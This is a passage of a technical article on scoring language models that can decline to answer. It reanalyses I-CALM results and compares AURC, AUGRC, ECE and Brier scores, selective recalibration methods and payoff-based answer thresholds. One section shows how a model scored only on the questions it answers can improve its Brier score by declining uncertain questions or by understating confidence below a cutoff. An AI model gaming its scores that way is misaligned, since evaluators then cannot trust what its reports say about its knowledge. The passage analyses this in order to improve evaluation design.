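| Full prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

When allowed to decline, Llama declined almost every question, so it withheld all its errors but also nearly all its right answers, and its *J* is close to zero. GPT-5 mini reached its lowest selective risk by declining many questions too, and it withheld more than half its right answers.

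*I-CALM* reports that the full prompt improved *J* by 28.7% over the confidence cutoff. That figure is the mean of the three models' percentage changes, which were −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so it mostly reflects Llama's gain. The average *J* was 0.36 with the cutoff and 0.44 with the full prompt, a 21% improvement.

The advantage was also weaker on harder questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the plain request produced error rates of 73% to 95%, the cutoff's *J* was about twice the full prompt's for GPT-5 mini (0.225 against 0.108) and almost the same for Gemini. Only Llama gained much from the cutoff (0.273 against 0.061).

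GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning effort, so its results may not hold when it reasons for longer. The paper's appendix also lists it under the access name of GPT-5.5, a different model. This may be a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about which model produced the figures.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

*I-CALM* also removed one component at a time for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | *J* | ECE, answered | ECE, all questions |
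|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 15 points | 10 points |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 21 points | 17 points |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | n/a | n/a |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | 15 points | 12 points |

Without the request for confidence, the model declined three quarters of the questions and got worse at choosing which ones to decline. Without the payoffs, it answered more questions and was wrong more often. Removing the principles changed which questions it answered but barely affected calibration.

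GPT-5 mini answered 84.8% of the questions when a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one point and declining earned nothing. Adding a reward of 0.4 points for declining cut that to 68.9%, and adding the principles cut it to 56.4%. The size of the reward hardly mattered within the range of the main tests, although a larger reward should make declining more attractive. As the reward rose from 0.2 to 0.8 points under the full prompt, coverage went from 58.9% to 56.4%, 59.1% and 60.5%.

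Only an extreme reward made a clear difference. Offering 40 points for "I don't know" raised error capture from 48% to 78% and lowered correct-answer retention from 90% to 68%. The starting figures match those for the prompt without principles. A penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer left error capture at 47%, consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that penalties had little effect. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 left coverage under the full prompt between 51% and 58%.

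Combining payoffs and principles also worked best on other models and tests. Across five models and three question sets, the full prompt gave a higher *J* in 14 of 15 cases than either the same prompt without principles or the prompt with neither principles nor a reward for declining. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified, where the principles raised error capture from 35% to 45% but cut correct-answer retention from 83% to 67%.

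### Calibration on answered and on all questions

The forced guesses also make it possible to calculate two ECEs for each model, one over the questions it answered and one over all questions, using its confidence in the forced guess wherever it declined. The table shows the PopQA results under the full prompt. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
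|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4% | 70.6% | 44.7% |
| ECE, answered | 14.7 points | 30.8 points | 49.7 points |
| ECE, all questions | 10.4 points | 33.2 points | 44.6 points |
| Brier score, answered | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.496 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.423 |
| Accuracy of forced guesses | 19.8% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| Brier score of forced guesses | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Declining does not always make a model look better calibrated, as the ECEs of GPT-5 mini and Gemini showed in the last section. Llama, like GPT-5 mini, looks worse calibrated on the questions it answered than on the whole test.

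The forced guesses explain the difference. GPT-5 mini's guesses were wrong four times in five, but it stated low confidence in them, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. They were therefore better calibrated than its direct answers, so leaving them out raises the ECE. Gemini's guesses were right about as often, but their Brier score was 0.37, which a model with that accuracy would get by stating a confidence of roughly 0.67 on every guess. Leaving out such overconfident guesses lowers the ECE.

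Llama had the highest *J* of the three, so it was the best at choosing what to decline, but it had by far the worst calibration. Fewer than half of its direct answers were correct, yet it stated very high confidence in them.

The pattern for GPT-5 mini holds across payoff schemes. *I-CALM* reports calibration for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini under the same 18 combinations of payoffs and principles. In all 36 cases, the ECE on answered questions is higher than the ECE on all questions.

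Gemini's result, however, depends on the test. On SimpleQA-Verified its ECE was 66.6 points on answered questions and 58.5 on all questions, while on PopQA the answered questions had the lower ECE. The other four models also had higher ECEs on answered questions than on all questions in SimpleQA-Verified. The gap grows where a model knows less, at least for GPT-5 mini. On the third of PopQA about the most popular entities, its ECE was 7.6 points on answered questions and 7.1 on all questions. On the least popular third, the figures were 25.1 and 17.9.

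The paper gives no confidence intervals for ECE, so the 2.4 points between Gemini's two PopQA figures deserve less weight than the larger gaps.

### Forced guesses and a run without the option

All these comparisons assume that a forced guess and its stated confidence match what the model would have produced without the option to decline. There are good reasons to doubt this. The guess comes just after "I don't know" in the same reply, and the model may state low confidence to stay consistent with that. The payoffs and principles are still in the prompt and could still affect the guess. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models recompute their answer probabilities when they are allowed to abstain.

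The plain request in *I-CALM* never mentions declining, so it provides a rough check on accuracy. If the few questions the model still left unanswered are counted as errors, the plain request and the full prompt with forced guesses compare as follows on PopQA.

| Accuracy on all questions | Plain request | Full prompt with forced guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45% to 46% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 54.5% |
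| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 26.9% |

GPT-5 mini has a range because the paper gives two slightly different error rates for the same run. The totals for GPT-5 mini and Gemini agree to within about a point. Llama lost 3.6 points under the full prompt, which is too much to be due to chance on 14,267 questions.

If Llama's whole loss fell on the declined questions, the model would have got about 16% of them right without the option to decline, compared with 9.5% for its forced guesses. Its correct-answer retention would then be 71% rather than 80.5%, and its *J* would drop from 0.49 to 0.38, which is still better than the confidence cutoff but by about half the margin.

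Matching totals do not settle the question for the other two models, because equal numbers of declined questions could have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The plain request also collected no confidences, so it can't be used to test the forced confidences.

*I-CALM* also shows how much a single sentence in the prompt can change the answers. With no principles in the prompt, GPT-5 mini's error rate over all questions, forced guesses included, was 55.5%. With only the principle "Do not make assumptions without evidence", it rose to 61.4%, while selective risk fell from 41.8% to 36.5%. The sentence may have made the model more careful about what it answered directly and less willing to commit to a real guess afterwards. An evaluator who saw only the second prompt would underestimate what the model knows by about six points.

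The forced confidences seem to depend even more on the prompt. On SimpleQA-Verified, Llama answered 90% of the questions when declining earned nothing and 48% under the full prompt. Its accuracy over all questions stayed at about 6% while its ECE over all questions fell from 83.5 to 59.4 points, so it must have stated lower confidence. The ECE on the questions it still answered remained close to 90 points, so the improvement came from questions it switched from answering to declining. Its forced confidence on these was much lower than the confidence it stated when it answered most of them directly.

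This weakens but does not overturn the comparison between answered and full-set calibration. GPT-5 mini's full-set ECE of 10.4 points depends on the low confidence in its forced guesses. If it had stated 60% on the same guesses in a run where it could not decline, its full-set ECE could be as high as 26 points, well above the 14.7 on answered questions, and declining would make it look better calibrated than it is. There is some evidence against so large a shift. When GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA fell from 85% to 56%, its full-set ECE fell only from 13.1 to 10.4 points, though the model could also decline in the 85% run.

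A better check is to run the whole test separately, with the same wording and the same request for confidence but without the option to decline. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence this way beforehand, and the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment had to answer every question before learning that they could skip any. An evaluator can then compare the forced guess with the answer from the separate run on each question.

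Some disagreement between the forced guesses and the model's ordinary answers is normal, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Two runs of the version without the option to decline show how much they vary. Suppose those runs agree with each other on 80% of the declined questions. If the forced guesses agree with each run on 79%, they are about as close to the model's ordinary answers as those answers are to each other. If they agree on only 60%, the option to decline has changed the answers. The same comparison works for average confidence, which matters more for a calibration score.

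In a separate run with the plain request, GPT-5 mini and Llama still left 3% to 4% of questions blank. The run also measures the model under a different prompt. That suits someone who plans to use the model where it cannot decline, but the forced guess is better for judging whether the model was wise to decline under a particular prompt, because it is closer to the answer that "I don't know" replaced.

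### Bounds without a guess

Often there is neither a guess nor a separate run, for example when an evaluator has only old transcripts. The declined questions still can't have produced just any result. If a model answers *C* questions correctly and *E* wrongly out of *N*, its accuracy on the full question set is lowest if it would have got every declined question wrong and highest if it would have got them all right:

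$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; \text{accuracy on all questions} \;\le\; \frac{N-E}{N}$$

Model A answered 64 of 100 questions and got 58 right, so its accuracy on all 100 would have been between 58% and 94%. The true figure was 67%. The width of this range always equals the share of questions declined, here 36 points.

The same reasoning gives bounds on calibration. If the evaluator knows that model A would state 90% confidence on every question, its full-set calibration gap lies between −4 and +32 points, its ECE between 0 and 32 points, and its Brier score between 0.058 and 0.346. The true values were +23 points, 23 points and 0.274. If the confidence on the declined questions is unknown too, the calibration gap lies between −36.4 and +35.6 points. The evaluator can't tell in either case whether the model is overconfident on the whole test. The bounds on *J* are −0.38 and +0.86, so the evaluator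 also can't tell from the transcripts whether model A declined skilfully or perversely.

Assumptions can narrow the range, and an evaluator should state them because they take the place of missing data. One is that the model would have been right no more often on the questions it declined than on those it answered, which lowers model A's upper limit from 94% to 90.6%. This is equivalent to assuming that *J* is not negative, and *I-CALM* found a positive *J* under the full prompt for all 15 combinations of model and question set. That evidence depends on the forced guesses, which were used to calculate every *J*.

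For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator might also assume that the model guesses at least as well as chance. With four options, the evaluator would expect model A to get at least 9 of its 36 declined questions right, which raises the lower limit to 67%. This assumption may not hold for questions with a tempting wrong answer, on which people and models can do worse than chance.

For real models, the limits on accuracy can be too wide to be useful. Under the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 36% of the PopQA questions correctly and declined 44%, so without forced guesses its accuracy on all the questions could be between 36% and 80%. Assuming it did no better on the declined questions than on those it answered lowers the upper limit to 64.5%. With the forced guesses counted, its accuracy was 45%.

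Limits of this kind are much more useful when a model declines few questions. Suppose a model answers 95 questions out of 100, states 90% confidence on each and gets 80 right. Its calibration gap over the full set lies between +0.5 and +10.5 points, so it is overconfident whatever it would have said on the other five, and however confidently. On TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions, the five models in *I-CALM* answered between 83.5% and 98.1% of the questions under the full prompt, so the limits on their accuracy would be 2 to 17 points apart. On PopQA, the limits for the three models in the tables above are 29 to 55 points apart.

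## Coverage–accuracy curves and calibration scores

Without guesses on the declined questions, an evaluator can only compute bounds. If the model gives an answer and a confidence for every question, through forced guesses or in a separate run, the evaluator can ignore its decisions to decline and instead count only the answers with confidence above a cutoff. Trying every cutoff produces a curve of error rate against coverage, and researchers on selective prediction usually report the area under it. That area measures how well the confidence ranks the answers, but not how well calibrated it is. Calibration scores depend little on ranking, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

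### Building a risk–coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a different stated confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and sets a confidence threshold that only the top answer meets. The evaluator then lowers the threshold to include one more answer at a time. At each threshold, the evaluator records the coverage and the selective risk.

| Confidence of the answer added | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
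|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | no | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 85% | yes | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | yes | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | yes | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 60% | no | 70% | 28.6% | 20% |
| 50% | yes | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | no | 90% | 33.3% | 30% |
| 30% | no | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With good confidence estimates, the curve stays near zero until only wrong answers remain to be added, then climbs. At full coverage, it always equals the model's error rate over all questions, which is 40% here.

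The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, AURC is 0.222, the mean of the ten selective risks. Some papers instead join the points with straight lines and measure the area beneath them, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for scientific questions. On these ten answers, that method gives 0.202 between 10% and 100% coverage. The difference shrinks as the test grows, but on a small test, figures from papers that use different methods may not be comparable.

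The last column of the table divides the errors by all ten questions instead of by the questions answered. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this the generalized risk. It is the chance that a question drawn from the whole test gets an answer and the answer is wrong. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area under the curve (AUGRC) of 0.13.

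The third common summary is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which served earlier as the measure of discrimination. Its usual name is AUROC, after a different curve that gives the same number. The ten answers contain six right and four wrong ones, so there are 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, and the AUROC is 0.79. Traub and colleagues derive an exact link between AUROC, accuracy *a* and AUGRC:

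$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

With an accuracy of 0.6 this gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, as before. The right-hand term remains even when the ranking is perfect, because a model that gets 40% of its answers wrong must include those errors as coverage rises to 100%. The left-hand term is the amount that an imperfect ranking adds. If the confidences are random, the AUROC is 0.5 and the AUGRC is half the error rate.

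### Why AURC overweights confident errors

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because a few very confident errors can dominate it. An error near the top of the ranking stays in the numerator of every selective risk that follows, and at first it is divided by a very small number of answers. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the exact weight. If an answer's confidence is higher than that of a share *G* of all answers, an error on it counts

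$$-\ln(1-G)$$

times in the AURC, and these weights average one. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 4.6 times and an error at the median 0.69 times, a ratio of more than six to one. In the AUGRC the weight is simply *G*, so the same two errors count 0.99 and 0.5, a ratio of about two to one.

The heavy weights can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Model X is wrong on its most confident answer and its two least confident ones. Model Y is wrong on its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident answers.

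| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.197 |

Model X ranks its answers better than model Y and is equally accurate, but its AURC is much worse. The single error at the top of its ranking accounts for nine tenths of that AURC.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four of its most confident ones produced the first four peaks of its curve. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so mistakes in the test may have worsened the method's AURC.

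Their wider benchmark compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which methods ranked in the top three on five of the six datasets. Each ranking was stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The choice of summary score therefore matters for image classifiers, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often that choice would change a conclusion about language models.

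Automatic grading may cause trouble there too, because it makes mistakes on free-form answers. Terven and colleagues graded short factual answers by matching them against a list of accepted ones. A reviewer checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so this is not an estimate of the overall grading error. But a correct answer marked wrong will often have high confidence, and the AURC weights errors most at high confidence.

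AURC still measures a real risk, since a user who sees only a model's most confident answer faces a selective risk of 100% if that answer is wrong. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a single chosen cutoff but object to averaging it over all cutoffs. Few evaluators care about a model that answers only 1% of the questions, and the estimate there rests on a handful of answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting the risk when the model has accepted fewer than 50 predictions. On a test of 1,000 questions, that excludes the part of the curve below 5% coverage.

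### Curves for language models

Recent work on language models often reports single points on the curve, which are easier to interpret than an area. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the confidence a model gives when checking its own answer with the average log-likelihood of the answer's words. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. At a 10% error rate, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions with the self-check and 0.9% without it.

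On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the self-check reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. The answer's total log-likelihood, which needs no second step, reduced it to 37.5%. A confidence signal that ranks answers well on one test may therefore rank them poorly on another, particularly where a model tends to be confident in its wrong answers.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports four summaries of the same confidence scores: ECE, AUROC, AUGRC and AURAC. AURAC uses accuracy instead of risk, so it weights confident errors as heavily as AURC does. ECE is worth reporting with the other three because they would not change if every confidence were much too high.

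Language models round the confidence they state, so ties are common, a problem that image classifiers mostly avoid. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that the usual formula for AURC assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. If 300 answers all carry 90%, no threshold can separate them, and a program that breaks ties by their order in the file draws an arbitrary curve. Zhou and colleagues write out an estimator that avoids this by accepting all tied answers together.

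### The same curve with different calibration

Every summary of the risk–coverage curve uses confidence only to order the answers. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that, with a threshold on confidence, performance reduces to how well confidence ranks the inputs. Any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence therefore leaves the curve unchanged.

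The earlier model states 95% confidence on 100 questions and gets 75 right, and it states 50% confidence on another 100 and gets 50 right. The table replaces 95% and 50% with other confidence levels, keeping the first higher than the second.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 10 points | 0.239 | 0.63 | 0.313 |
| 75% and 50% | 0 points | 0.219 | 0.63 | 0.313 |
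| 99% and 98% | 36 points | 0.363 | 0.63 | 0.313 |

The model in the last row assigns near-certain confidence to every answer and is wrong more than a third of the time, yet it has the same risk–coverage curve as the perfectly calibrated model in the row above.

Conversely, a model can be well calibrated but unable to rank its answers. The earlier model that gives its overall accuracy, 70%, as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its curve is flat at 30% error, so its AURC is 0.30. A model with the same accuracy and a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.05 on a large test.

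Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to judge whether its own answers to TriviaQA questions were true, turned the judgment into a probability, and rescaled that probability using 500 separate questions. The rescaling left the AUROC at 0.779 and cut the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. They also trained a separate model to judge the answers, which changed the ranking and raised the average AUROC to 0.852. After rescaling, the Brier score was 0.154.

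Rescaling still matters when a threshold is used, because it determines which point on the curve the threshold selects. Terven and colleagues applied probability thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and averaged the results. The raw probabilities gave a coverage of 71.0% and a selective risk of 35.7%, and the rescaled ones gave 20.2% and 23.0%. At equal coverage, both would have released the same answers and so had the same risk. The trained judge changed the curve itself. At the 0.65 threshold, it released about 41% of the answers with a selective risk of 16.2%, while the original judge with rescaled probabilities released 40.2% with a risk of 23.0%.

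Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar separation between calibration and selective performance in models that diagnose intensive-care patients. They measured selective performance by the AUROC of the diagnosis among the patients the model kept, summarized over all levels of coverage. Temperature scaling, a standard way to rescale confidence, reduced ECE from 2.08 to 1.97 points and left selective performance at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised selective performance to 0.764 but more than doubled ECE, to 4.88 points.

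They nevertheless blame miscalibration for their models' poor selective performance. This is consistent with the claim that only ranking matters, because their models were miscalibrated by different amounts on different conditions, with the worst overconfidence on the rare ones. When a model is more overconfident on one group of cases than another, that group's errors move up the ranking. Correcting each group separately would reorder the answers and could improve the curve, but correcting all of them with one function can't.

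### The model's own decisions on the curve

The curve shows what happens when an evaluator applies different cutoffs to a model's stated confidence. A model that decides when to decline has a single point, its own coverage and selective risk, which need not lie on the curve. Model A, which states 90% on every question, has a flat curve at its overall error rate of 33%. When it declined 36 hard questions, it reached 64% coverage with a selective risk of 9.4%, far below the curve. A point below the curve means the model's own choice of questions led to a lower error rate than a confidence cutoff would have at the same coverage, and a point above it means a higher error rate.

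This comparison works only if the curve covers the full question set. If an evaluator draws it from only the answered questions, the 64 answers count as the whole test, and Model A's curve becomes a flat line at 9.4% that ends at an apparent 100% coverage. Two models' curves would then describe different sets of questions, because each would include only the questions that model answered.

Some omissions of this kind are hard to avoid. Terven and colleagues asked for a best short answer to every question, but the model sometimes declined or gave an invalid reply. Their AUROC and Brier scores therefore cover 1,784 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 349 of the 500 questions from NQ-Open, a harder set built from real search queries. All their scoring methods used the same answers, so comparisons between the methods are fair. Comparisons with a different language model that declined other questions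 would be less fair.

### The Brier score on an answered subset

The Brier score has these problems too. It reflects both calibration and ranking, but when computed only on the questions a model answers, it also reflects how easy those questions are for that model. Model A's Brier score fell from 0.274 to 0.085 when the model declined hard questions.

A standard way to split the score makes the reason visible. Let *w*(*c*) be the share of answers with stated confidence *c*, acc(*c*) their accuracy, and *a* the accuracy over all the answers scored. Then

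$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_c w(c)\bigl(\text{acc}(c)-c\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_c w(c)\bigl(\text{acc}(c)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the loss from stating confidence levels that differ from the model's accuracy at those levels. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty is the score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. It is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The grouping loss and irreducible loss from the earlier split add up to base-rate uncertainty minus resolution.

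The table gives the formula's results for model A and for the model that states 95% or 50% confidence. The second model answers only the questions where it would state 95%.

| | Model A, all 100 | Model A, 64 answered | 95%/50% model, all 200 | 95%/50% model, 100 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.0529 | 0.0000 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.2211 | 0.0850 | 0.2344 | 0.1875 |
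| Brier score | 0.2740 | 0.0850 | 0.2388 | 0.2275 |

Nearly three quarters of model A's improvement in Brier score comes from lower base-rate uncertainty, because it declines most of the hard questions and is more accurate on the rest. When the other model can decline, its calibration loss doubles and its resolution falls to zero, but its Brier score still improves because the questions it answers have lower base-rate uncertainty.

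Holding the answers fixed removes this effect. Terven and colleagues compared their scoring methods on the same answers, so base-rate uncertainty was the same for every method. Their rescaling also never gave two different confidences the same value, so resolution didn't change. The whole drop from 0.314 to 0.189 therefore came from better calibration.

The effect also undermines the main theoretical reason for using the Brier score, which is that it is proper. A score is proper if a model gets its best expected result by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *c*, its expected Brier score on the question is

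$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the second term when the evaluator picks the questions, so its best choice is to state *c* = *p*. If the model can choose which questions to answer, it can lower the average of the second term by declining those where it is unsure.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50. If it answers all 100 and reports these probabilities as its confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.144. If it answers only the first 50, the expected score is 0.048, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The expected score is best when the model answers only the question it is most likely to get right, so averaging over answered questions gives it no incentive to report its confidence on the rest. For the questions it does answer, reporting the true probability still gives the best expected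 score, provided that the reported confidence doesn't affect which answers are counted.

If the evaluator drops answers below some stated confidence, the model can also improve its score by misstating its confidence. Suppose answers stated at under 55% count as declined. The model can state 50% on questions where it believes it has a 60% chance of being right, which improves its expected score from 0.144 to 0.048. Adding a fixed loss for each declined question would remove the advantage of declining nearly everything, since declining would help only where the model's expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed loss.

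### Declining in order to be calibrated

In all of these cases, calibration on the answered questions is a by-product of decisions made for other reasons. Fisch and colleagues instead aim for it directly, with a selector that declines an input when the model's confidence is unreliable, even if it is high, and keeps an input with confidence near 50% if that confidence is reliable.

The motivating case is a model that reads a chest scan and estimates the chance of lung cancer within six years. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knows the risk might choose a very different care plan. A selector that keeps only confident predictions would reject this patient's scan and keep those with an obvious outcome, where radiologists need the least help. Confidence here means the estimated risk of cancer, not the chance that an answer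 is right. When the model declines a scan, it may still give a prediction and withhold only the risk estimate.

Fisch and colleagues prove by construction that some selector can always reach the required coverage without increasing the average calibration error. For each confidence level, their selector computes the gap between the stated confidence and the true frequency. It accepts inputs from the levels with the smallest gaps until it reaches the required coverage, and declines the rest.

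For the model that states 95% or 50% confidence, with a required coverage of half, the rule does the opposite of a confidence threshold. It keeps the 100 answers at 50%, which are perfectly calibrated, and declines the 100 at 95%, which are 20 points overconfident.

| | Answer all 200 | Keep the 95% answers | Keep the 50% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |
| ECE | 10 points | 20 points | 0 points |

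The calibration error falls to zero, but accuracy also drops considerably. On a risk–coverage curve, this selector would do worse than choosing at random which answers to keep.

The proof does not guarantee that the error reaches zero, and its construction requires the true frequency at every confidence level, which nobody has in practice. The construction also sorts inputs only by their stated confidence, but a useful selector needs more information than that. Given model A's answers, all stated at 90%, the construction would keep every one of them and leave the error at 23 points.

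The network that Fisch and colleagues train as a selector receives the confidence, the predicted category and several measures of how unusual the input is. It assigns each input *i* a value *s*ᵢ between 0 (decline) and 1 (keep). With *c*ᵢ as the confidence and *z*ᵢ as the outcome, training reduces a sum over pairs of inputs:

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i\, s_j\, (z_i-c_i)^2\, (z_j-c_j)^2\, k(c_i,c_j)$$

The function *k* is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and shrinks as they move apart. The penalty is therefore largest when the selector keeps two inputs with similar confidence whose outcomes were both far from that confidence. Another term penalizes values of *s* near zero, to stop the selector from declining everything. After training, a cutoff on *s* sets the coverage.

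The sum is an upper bound on the calibration error, used because it is easier to train on. It uses the squared distance between each prediction and its single outcome, which is never small for a prediction of 50%, even a well-calibrated one. The objective therefore penalizes uncertain inputs as well as badly calibrated ones, as the Brier score does. The trained selector still behaved differently from a confidence threshold. On scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, the threshold kept mainly patients with a low predicted risk and declined a disproportionate number who later developed cancer. The patients kept by the trained selector had a spread of predicted risks much closer to that of all patients.

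Fisch and colleagues' 18% to 25% reduction in calibration error is measured by the area under a curve like the risk–coverage curve, but with calibration error on the vertical axis and coverage starting at 5%. The test images had kinds of distortion that were absent from the selector's training, and the test scans came from a different hospital population. Results varied more for the scans because the test set had only 1,337 of them.

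Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, trained a selector together with a function that rescales the confidence. Fisch and colleagues did not rescale the confidence, but Zollo and colleagues argue that much of the possible reduction in calibration error comes from doing so. A rescaling function with one or two parameters can't fit every kind of input, so the selector declines the inputs that the function fits badly. In experiments on medical images and image classification, using the selector and the rescaling together gave lower calibration error than using either alone.

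Zollo and colleagues also changed how training controls coverage, by training the selector for one exact coverage. For accuracy, one ranking of the inputs is best at every coverage, so a selector trained for 80% coverage can also be used at 60%. This doesn't hold for calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, and declining one answer can expose the error in another. They acknowledge that their method can reduce accuracy. Among answers given with 70% confidence, it may decline those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time.

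*Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) combines the selector with Bayesian training, which averages over many plausible versions of a network. It adds a score for how far an input lies from the training data, because confidence is expected to be less reliable for distant inputs. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) sets out the same objective. These studies concern classifiers with a fixed list of categories. Terven and colleagues trained a selector for a language model, but to predict whether an answer is correct. It declines the answers it rates least likely to be correct, so it aims at accuracy, and calibration enters only in the rescaling step before the threshold.

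## How the threshold for answering is set

A confidence threshold determines which questions are counted as answered. It can be derived from the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", or from a limit on the error rate among released answers. Either the model applies the threshold itself, or a separate program applies it after the model has answered every question.

### The threshold that payoffs imply

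Suppose a right answer earns *R* points, a wrong one *W* and declining *D*, with *R* greater than *W*. A model whose chance of being right is *p* expects *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* points from answering. Answering is better than declining when this exceeds *D*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{D-W}{R-W}$$

The rule of answering only when the expected payoff is higher than the payoff for declining goes back to Chow (1970), who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. *I-CALM* gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, so the model should answer when its probability of being correct is above (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 70%.

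| Right | Wrong | Declined | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +3 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.75 | 75% |
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |

The threshold stays the same if all three payoffs double or rise by the same amount. If *t* is the threshold, *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, and *R* and *W* are the payoffs for right and wrong answers, then answering instead of declining gains (*R* − *W*)(*p* − *t*) points on average. A wrong decision on a question near the threshold therefore loses few points, while answering a question the model has almost no chance of getting right loses many.

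### Why calibration has to come before selection

The rule uses the true chance of being right, but in practice a program can only compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Model A from the earlier sections states 90% confidence on all 100 questions, although it is right on 95% of the 60 easy ones and 25% of the 40 hard ones. The table applies the 70% threshold to three versions of its confidence, with payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining.

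| Confidence compared with 70% | Questions answered | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question, as stated | 100 | 34 |
| 67% on every question, calibrated | 0 | 40 |
| 95% on easy questions, 25% on hard ones | 60 | 70 |

The stated confidence does worse than declining everything. Calibrating it prevents that loss, but the model needs discrimination as well to earn 70 points.

The threshold decides which questions get answered, so the model's confidence has to be accurate on the full question set, not only on the questions the model chose to answer. Model A's stated confidence of 90% looked accurate once it had declined 36 hard questions. If an engineer relied on that, switched off the model's own declining and released every answer with stated confidence above 70%, the system would release all 100 answers and earn 34 points.

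Calibration scores computed only on answered questions miss underconfidence below the threshold. If a model with a 70% threshold states 60% confidence on questions it would get right 85% of the time, it withholds all of those answers, so the scores don't include them.

The rule can tolerate some miscalibration, because it makes the right decision whenever the accuracy at a given confidence level is on the same side of the threshold as the stated confidence. If answers stated at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the model should still give them when the threshold is 70%, but not when it is 90%. Changing the payoffs moves the threshold, so anyone who may change them later needs calibration at every confidence level.

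### Do models follow announced payoffs?

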